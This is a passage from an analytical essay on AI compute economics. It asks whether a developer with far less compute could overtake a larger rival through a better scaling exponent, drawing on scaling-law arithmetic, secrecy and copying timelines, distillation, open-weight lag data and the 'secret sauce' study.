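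The last column measures the lead by how much compute the old method would need to reach each developer's loss. With the new exponent, those amounts are 10^29 and 10^26 FLOP, a ratio of 1,000. The lead in new-method compute is still 100, so the figure of 1,000 depends on using the old method as the reference. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, for example, the advantage of mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year as compute grows, but their advantage over ordinary transformers does not grow.

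Which measure matters depends on the task. Under the simple formula accuracy = e^(−R·T), when both developers adopt the new exponent, the larger developer's accuracy advantage on a one-token answer shrinks from 9 percentage points to 6. On a task that needs 30 correct tokens in a row, that advantage grows from 5 points to 31. The smaller developer's model still improves on the one it had before the discovery, as its total loss falls from 1.90 to 1.80.

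### Why larger developers tend to gain more

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of improved efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, because it now takes less compute. The performance effect lets every developer reach a higher level with the compute it already has. For example, in 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of what OpenAI had paid two years earlier, but by 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4, at a reported cost of up to $100 million.

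In the worked example, the method lowers the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.80 from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP (the access effect). It also lowers the loss a developer can reach with 10^26 FLOP from 1.80 to 1.73 (the performance effect). So if everyone has the method, the largest developers reach new abilities first, and smaller ones follow as efficiency improves further.

Pilz and colleagues' argument does not depend on the slopes of the curves, and they allow for exceptions. When performance has a ceiling, as in recognising handwritten digits, the leader has little left to gain and others catch up. Even a small remaining lead can be worth a lot if developers compete directly, as in financial trading.

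The argument is stronger for improvements that depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that about a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law implies over ten years, but 3,360-fold at a typical 2023 compute budget. Developers that trained at the frontier got far more of that progress than those that stayed small.

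Forethought makes the same comparison with figures from an earlier version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold with compute growing as it actually did, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. Both totals depend on the long extrapolation from small experiments discussed earlier, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

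Forethought also thinks the paper may understate the effect of scale. It cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary transformers grew with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and both are well above the factor of about 2 from the comparisons described earlier. If either is right, mixture-of-experts, the most widely used recent change in architecture, has also helped large developers more than small ones.

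### Could research aimed at small budgets do better?

Past improvements may have favoured large budgets because the researchers who found them were working towards large budgets. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, develop this reply with two simple models. In the first, a developer's capability is

capability = A·T

where A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. Better algorithms then help everyone in the same proportion. The second model is an extreme case of progress that favours scale:

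capability = min(A, T)·T

In this model, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until compute grows. When algorithms are very good, a developer with a hundredth of its rival's compute would have a ten-thousandth of the rival's capability on this index, compared with a hundredth in the first model.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress has favoured scale, but point out that developers had little reason to look for anything else, because their compute was growing quickly and they wanted methods that would work well on next year's larger machines. A developer facing a long-term limit on compute would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

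Some evidence suggests that such methods exist. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), improvements that do not depend on scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 in small GPT-type models. Improvements that do depend on scale made the small models worse, but matched the baseline as the models grew. Forethought cites a paper that found the reverse for data filtering, which helped at small scale but did harm once compute was large enough.

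The evidence for much larger gains at small scale is weak. Academics have worked with small budgets for years, and the scale-independent components that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total. But large developers went on to use most of those components, so the tests would have missed a method that helps only small runs.

If the smaller developer expects its rival to copy whatever it finds, it should want a method whose gain fades with scale. Suppose a method has a gain of 10 at 10^24 FLOP, meaning the old method would need 10^25 to match it, and no gain at 10^26. If both developers use it, the larger one's lead in old-method compute falls from 100 to 10. The method narrows the lead even after it is copied because its exponent is worse, at about 0.08, half the old one. A better exponent would help the smaller developer only while the method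 stayed private.

### How long a method could stay private

A smaller developer with a private method keeps its advantage until the larger developer learns of the method, gets it to work and trains a model with it.

The larger developer may learn of a better method quickly, because the idea behind it can be short. The main idea of the optimizer ADANA, for instance, fits in one sentence. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider such insights harder to protect than a model's parameters. A company can keep the parameters on a few secured servers, but its insights are also in code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. They still think the problem is manageable, and say that the right level of protection depends on the insight and on who might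 want it.

AI companies have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think advances now spread mainly when employees change companies, and otherwise through leaks and independent discovery.

Staff moves probably favour the larger developer, which can pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Researchers also take ideas from large laboratories to small ones, but those ideas don't help a small developer keep its own method private.

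A rival can also reconstruct a method once it knows that the method works. In July 2021, about seven months after DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 first appeared, a small academic team released a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew some high-level features of AlphaFold 2's design but not the exact architecture or training method, which DeepMind published on the same day as RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold was less accurate, scoring about 80% on one measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

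Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and several other developers had reasoning models within months, including DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI reports hearing by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the method may have been private for much longer than two weeks.

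The small gaps between leading developers suggest that private methods rarely give anyone a long lead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is a little over four months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* likewise doubts that AI companies have much "secret sauce", since open-weight models are not far behind despite less compute and worse data. Part of that closeness may come from training on the outputs of rivals' models, which can transfer abilities without revealing the method.

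Known cases of copying are a biased sample because they exclude secrets that nobody discovered. The correction of Kaplan and colleagues' scaling rule suggests that some advantages could last longer than those cases indicate. Anyone with a moderate budget could have found the error, but Hoffmann and colleagues published the correction two years after the original paper. A developer that noticed the error in 2020 and said nothing might have kept its advantage until 2022.

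A smaller developer can delay copying by not releasing its model. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025) reported that OpenAI would wait months to release a model with gold-medal-level results in mathematics. But a small company that holds back its best model gives up the revenue, and some of the publicity, that could help pay for more compute.

Based on these cases, a new method would probably stay private for three to twelve months after a released model showed that it worked. If rivals had no sign that it existed, it might stay private for two years. Both estimates are rough and exclude the time the developer spends on the method before release.

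### How quickly the rival could retrain

A larger developer that learns how the method works must still train a new model to benefit from it. Epoch AI considers three months a plausible length for a new training run. It was discussing small developers copying large ones, which extend their lead during those months, but a large developer copying a small one would also face this delay.

A large developer can match the smaller one's model much sooner than that. With the new method, it needs only 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of its budget. If its machines take three months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, they could in principle complete one of 10^24 in about a day, or in nine days using a tenth of the machines. Reinforcement learning and testing would add time, and training a small model may not use a large cluster efficiently. The large developer needs the full three months only to restore its lead.

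Tuning could delay the larger developer further. A researcher can explain an idea in a conversation, but the smaller developer may have needed months of experiments to find the rules for scaling the learning rate and other settings. If the larger developer learned only the main idea, it would have to repeat that work. It could run many of the experiments at once, since the ladder of runs described earlier takes less than a thousandth of its 10^26 FLOP budget.

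The smaller developer can best use this time to turn its lead into compute of its own, but a year is a short time to do that. SSI planned to multiply its compute tenfold within a year, while frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. If a small developer could sustain tenfold growth against a rival growing fivefold, the compute gap would halve every year. A hundredfold gap would take six to seven years to close, far longer than any estimate of how long a method can be kept private.

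### Who is likelier to find such a method

Finding a new method often takes little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight GPUs, so a developer with 10^24 FLOP could repeat them about 25,000 times. Limiting compute to the amount used to train GPT-2, or hardware to eight H100 GPUs, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations.

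These figures make discovery look easier than it is. Barnett counted only the experiments that the papers reported, leaving out failed attempts, earlier work that the innovations built on, and later tests at larger scale. Many of the 36 innovations make training faster without changing the loss curve. Nine took almost no compute in total to develop because they perform the same calculations more efficiently, though some of these need many GPUs to test.

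The compute used to develop each innovation has also been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP, which is the smaller developer's entire budget in the worked example. Some of the growth may come from researchers using more compute because they have more. Barnett expects that if compute were more limited, they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

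Scale matters more for an exponent than for most innovations because small experiments can overstate or understate an idea's value at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas show their value only in larger models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes multi-query attention, a memory-saving method that researchers introduced in 2019 and tested mainly on small models. Memory wasn't a serious constraint for those models, so the benefit wasn't obvious until models grew.

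Forethought's argument that scale makes such methods easier to notice therefore applies to rivals as well as to the discoverer. If both developers in the worked example test the new method with a thousandth of their budgets, the smaller one finds a gain of about 3 at 10^21 FLOP, and the larger one finds a gain of about 32 at 10^23 FLOP. If poor tuning makes the method ten times less efficient, it still looks about three times as efficient as the old one to the larger developer, but worse than the old one to the smaller developer.

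The larger developer can also test more methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and that Chinese companies had similar proportions. If both developers in the example split their compute this way, the smaller has 9 × 10^24 FLOP left for experiments and the larger has 9 × 10^26. If a careful test of one method takes 4 × 10^22 FLOP, the smaller could test about 225 methods and the larger about 22,500.

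That comparison favours the larger developer by 100 to 1 only if it has enough good ideas to test, and it would probably run out long before testing 22,500. Epoch AI adds that a large company may prefer a proven recipe because a failed run costs it more, while a shortage of compute can push a developer towards risky ideas that save a lot of compute. DeepSeek, for example, developed a more efficient form of attention and a widely used method of reinforcement learning.

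Still, Epoch AI notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, and it expects developers with more compute to innovate at least as fast as smaller ones. There are also many small laboratories and universities, so a better exponent is much more likely to come from somewhere among them than from any particular one, and whichever finds it may publish it.

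### Measuring progress at fixed compute

It is hard to tell from company figures how much a developer can gain without more compute, because companies measure progress while their budgets grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how to correct for this. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, the apparent gain is about 3.3-fold.

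Part of that gain may exist only because the second run was larger. To remove that part, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget, then estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at fixed compute is a factor of 2.5. Davidson concludes that the bias is probably small, because companies are likely to measure their progress every few months, and their compute doesn't grow much in that time. He is guessing at how they measure progress and asks them to publish the data.

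If Davidson is right, large developers are still finding many improvements that would work without more compute, so a developer with a fixed budget could find some too. But his correction covers a threefold difference in compute, and the two developers here differ by a factor of a hundred. If the gain shrank by the same proportion for every threefold reduction in compute, a method would be worth about 3.3 times as much to the larger developer as to the smaller one. In the worked example, which has a much better exponent, the factor is 10. So a bias that is too small to matter when one company compares its own successive methods can be important when comparing companies of very different sizes.

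### What AI-run research changes

When AI systems do part of the research, developers use compute to run AI researchers as well as experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat human labour, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers as separate inputs to algorithmic progress. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer with a hundred times the compute can run many more AI researchers, and Epoch AI expects this to widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

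Using more AI agents as researchers doesn't yet bring proportionally more progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1% of speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. A small developer can afford a few thousand dollars, so on tasks like this one it could get most of what current agents offer. The result comes from a single task, and better agents may keep finding improvements for longer.

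A larger risk for the smaller developer is that better models speed up research enough to produce still better models, even if other inputs don't grow. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, this requires research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capability. They put the recent figure at no more than about 9%, based on a fourfold increase in productivity that Anthropic staff reported and that is probably an overestimate. The figure appears to be rising. If it passed 15%, the developer with the best internal models could increase its lead over everyone who had to rely on public ones.

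AI systems will probably help least with the kind of discovery the smaller developer needs. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to contribute most to work whose results take few resources to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less to work whose results take many more, such as designing architectures. Checking an exponent falls in the second group because it requires training runs over several orders of magnitude of compute. At present, a large developer may not have enough good ideas to use all its experimental compute, which leaves room for a small team with an unusual idea. If AI systems could supply many good ideas, progress would be limited by the compute available to test them, and the larger developer has a hundred times as much.

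## How smaller developers have caught up so far

Developers with less compute have repeatedly come within a few months of the leaders. Efficient designs, better training text, and training on a stronger model's outputs are enough to explain the known cases. No smaller developer is publicly known to have had a better scaling exponent than its rivals.

### The current lag

Most comparisons use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because many developers with less compute release their models this way. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's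 Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon has plenty of compute, so a lag on this measure doesn't always come from a lack of it.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general capability, where Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3's score as 160, between GPT-5.4's 157 from March and GPT-5.5's 162 from April, while the leading closed models scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar lag on AISI's own tests of four to seven months for GLM-5.2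 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Public tests may make the lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

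### Matching an older model and matching the current one

Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude Fable 5.2 led in early December with a score of 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Raschka also points out that closed companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

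An older model is good enough for many uses, and Fogelson and colleagues showed that the gap must eventually close on any test with a maximum score. But Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, observes that the best closed models keep unlocking more valuable tasks, so open models are always catching up. The claim about exponents is more ambitious than this record of catching up, because it requires the smaller developer to match the larger one's current models.

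Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a further factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. If his central guess is right, the leaders' effective compute grows 50-fold a year, so a developer with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would trail by roughly seven months from the difference in compute alone.

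| Yearly gain from software | Yearly growth in effective compute | Expected lag, 10-fold compute gap | Expected lag, 100-fold compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10 | 50 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 50 | 250 | 5 months | 10 months |

The frontier companies have roughly ten times as much compute as their poorer competitors. The six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity is therefore about what the central guess predicts for developers whose methods are no better than the leaders'. On the same guess, the shorter lag in general capability, three to four months, implies that the best open developers get about three or four times as much from their compute as the leaders would, at least on these tests. An efficiency gain of that size, well-chosen data or training on the leaders' outputs could explain the shorter lag.

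### Chinchilla and Gopher

DeepMind's Chinchilla is the clearest case of a better method producing a better model with about the same compute. In 2022 it outperformed the company's own Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and trained on nearly five times as many tokens, using about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. It scored over 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It also outperformed Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and Nvidia model trained with about 1.5 times as much compute as Chinchilla.

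The gain came from dividing compute better between model size and data. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with Chinchilla's ratio of data to model size would have needed about 30% of Gopher's compute to reach Gopher's loss, which is a little over a threefold gain in compute efficiency.

Of all the cases, DeepMind's result comes closest to a changed exponent, because the saving grows with scale. But it is weak evidence that a small developer could overtake a large one, because DeepMind belongs to Google, had a large budget of its own and published the result.

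### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to its technical report, the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives DeepSeek's V3 a score of 94.1 on a composite of four benchmarks, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's training compute, but Meta has disclosed it for Llama 3.1 405B, which makes that comparison firmer. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11 times as much as V3 used, and the model scored 86 on the same composite.

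V3 and Llama trained on similar amounts of text, so nearly all the difference in compute comes from the number of parameters each uses per token, 37 billion for V3 and 405 billion for Llama. V3's mixture-of-experts design is therefore an important part of the explanation. Published estimates of how much compute such designs save range from a factor of about 2 to 7 or more. That leaves a factor of roughly 1.5 to 6 to be explained by better data, other refinements and five more months of progress shared across the field.

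Researchers have not settled whether mixture-of-experts improves the exponent, so V3 may have benefited from a slightly steeper curve. Any such advantage was also available to other developers, because researchers had published mixture-of-experts language models years earlier and DeepSeek described its own version when it released V3.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which added reinforcement learning to V3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, summarises an analysis in which R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek caught up quickly partly because the method was new and a competitive amount of it still took little compute. For R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took less than 4% as much compute as pretraining.

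By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release, counting from OpenAI's release of o1-preview. DeepSeek had matched the first reasoning model, but OpenAI had already announced a much better one, o3.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has come closer to the frontier than DeepSeek did. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot's model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. For a few weeks, an open developer was level with some of the leaders' current models on this index.

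The training compute for Moonshot's K3 and K3.1 Pro appears not to be public. Epoch AI estimates that the earlier K2.5 took about an eleventh as much training compute as GPT-5, but K3 is much larger than K2.5, with 2.8 trillion total parameters.

Moonshot claims that K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2, but a single ratio, without figures at several compute budgets, is not evidence of a steeper scaling curve. K3.1 Pro improved on K3 mainly through later training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports Moonshot's statement that it used substantially more compute for reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Part of the progress therefore came from using more compute.

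American companies have accused Chinese developers of owing much of their progress to training on American models' outputs. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that these accusations grew louder in autumn 2026, after Anthropic strengthened its defences against such copying and Chinese developers then released no notable flagship model for two months. Many people took the gap as confirmation. Moonshot replied that K3's gains came from its own architecture, and the commentary lists a new optimizer, two changes to attention and a new mixture-of-experts design.

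佘 treats K3.1 Pro as a counterexample to the accusations, since Moonshot improved its model after the defences went up. The counterexample is weak because K3.1 Pro builds on K3, and Moonshot could have already collected any outputs it used. The two explanations are also compatible, since a company can design a better architecture and train it on a rival's answers.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

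Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher's developer uses a great deal of compute to train it, but the student learns from the teacher's answers, so its own training can take far less. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute.

Saving 97% of the compute reduces it by a factor of about 33, which is more than enough to cover the tenfold gap between the frontier and its poorer competitors. A small developer that could repeat this saving could match an existing model without a better exponent. If the teacher model belongs to someone else, published figures don't show the saving, because they report the student's compute and leave out the teacher's.

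Distillation is much less useful for overtaking the teacher model than for catching up with it. The student's developer has to wait for the teacher's release, collect its outputs and then train on them, and the rival can restrict access to the teacher. Distillation is therefore a good explanation for why a developer keeps arriving a few months late, but not for how it could arrive first.

It can be hard to tell whether a developer trained on another's model outputs deliberately. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added them deliberately. Any developer that trains on recent web text trains on some model outputs by accident.

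The same accident can spoil a test of a claimed exponent if only the new method's training text includes a stronger model's answers.

### The "secret sauce" study

Case studies can mislead because people write about the surprising ones. The MIT study by Mertens and colleagues, which attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, is a broader check. Most of its data come from a public leaderboard of open models, with hand-collected figures for training tokens. The researchers had to use outside estimates of compute for the large closed models, and they left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use while answering.

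They first converted each MMLU-Pro score y, adjusted for guessing, into log-odds, ln(y/(1−y)), which removes the ceiling at 100%. They then fitted

log-odds = constant + b·log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures progress that everyone shared, the developer term measures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79.

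Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer explained 14%, and shared progress explained about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to the individual model. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

The table breaks down two changes over the period, in log-odds, and the breakdowns differ. The first change is the improvement in the best model, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The second is from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, an early and a late model that both scored just above 15%.

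| Source of the change | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement, meaning that the combined effect of all other factors was negative. Developers below the frontier reached the same score with one-fiftieth of the compute, and their own methods contributed about as much as shared progress did.

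The study's estimate that compute accounts for 80–90% of the improvement at the frontier is less certain than it looks, partly because it depends on a doubtful figure for GPT-4.5. The study puts that model at 10^27.6 FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list. If GPT-4.5 used only as much as Grok 4, compute would contribute 2.2 to the log-odds instead of 2.9. Among the larger models of the major developers, a tenfold increase in compute also raised the log-odds by only 0.47. With that slope and the lower estimate for GPT-4.5, compute contributes 1.3, about half of the improvement, which still makes it the largest single cause.

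The researchers checked their result by excluding closed models with estimated compute, which left DeepSeek's V3 as the best model. But they put V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, the usual formula's result for all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the 37 billion that V3 uses per token gives 10^24.5 FLOP. That is about one-eighteenth of the researchers' figure and four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At the study's main slope, that fourfold increase explains about a quarter of V3's improvement over Llama 2. The study's estimate that DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers is therefore probably too low.

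The largest efficiency advantages among developers appear to involve distillation. In the study, Microsoft and Nvidia are about 60 times as efficient as small developers. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, can do. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. The study's compute figure for Minitron matches training on those 94 billion tokens alone. The original model was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 300 times as much compute. Much of what the study measures as "secret sauce" below the frontier may therefore come from compute used earlier to train a larger model.

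### Falling prices

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Scoring 75% cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

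These figures measure the cost of running a model, which can fall while the training curve stays the same. Developers can cut this cost with better chips, smaller profit margins, shorter reasoning or distillation, or by over-training small models, which means using more data than is compute-optimal. Epoch AI reports that open developers have increased the ratio of training tokens to active parameters by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and recent models have about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

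Even a fall in the training compute needed to reach one level of performance is not enough to determine the exponent. Suppose a new method reaches a loss of 1.90 with a twentieth of the compute. It might reduce compute twentyfold at every scale, or it might follow the steeper curve of the worked example, where the reduction is about 5-fold at a loss of 2.12, 22-fold at 1.90 and 100-fold at 1.80.

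Falling prices also don't favour smaller developers in particular. Both models in the GPQA example came from OpenAI. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat to the leaders because the leaders' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance.

### Chip limits

Better methods do not seem to replace compute easily, even for an efficient developer like Moonshot. Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November article in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who said that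 Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to chips overseas.

If effective compute at the frontier grows 50-fold a year, six more months between releases would let the frontier advance by a further factor of about 7. Moonshot would need two more improvements as large as its claimed 2.5-fold gain to make up most of that. The forecast comes from people with a stake in the policy, and the rule is too new for anyone to have observed its effect. But China already starts from a weak position. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States.

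A better exponent would not protect a developer from such a loss, because the gain shrinks as the developer's compute shrinks. In the worked example, cutting the smaller developer's compute from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP lowers the new method's gain from 100 to about 32, while a constant-factor method would keep its full gain.

### Looking for a private exponent

The only statistical test of the slope in these data is inconclusive. Mertens and colleagues let the effect of compute vary between periods to check whether shared progress had made the curve steeper. The estimated slope rose by a quarter, from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the standard error on the increase was larger than the increase. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of a third to a rise of more than 80%. These slopes also describe test scores, so they do not translate directly into exponents for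 loss. The researchers had too few models from each company to repeat the test for individual developers, so they could not check whether any of them had a private advantage.

A developer with a steeper scaling curve should also get further ahead of what its compute would predict as it trains larger models. Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 days for K3.1 Pro, which is consistent with a steeper curve. But at 50-fold growth a year, those 31 days equal a factor of only about 1.4 in effective compute, which the extra reinforcement learning could easily explain.

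A developer with a secret method would have no reason to publish the curves that prove it, so the lack of a public case is only moderate evidence that no such method exists. It is stronger evidence that no smaller developer has already used a large advantage at scale. A hundredfold gain would let a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute release a model as good as the leader's current one, and outsiders would notice even if they could not explain it. The developers that have come closest had closer to a tenth of the leader's compute, and they have usually matched models that were several months old.
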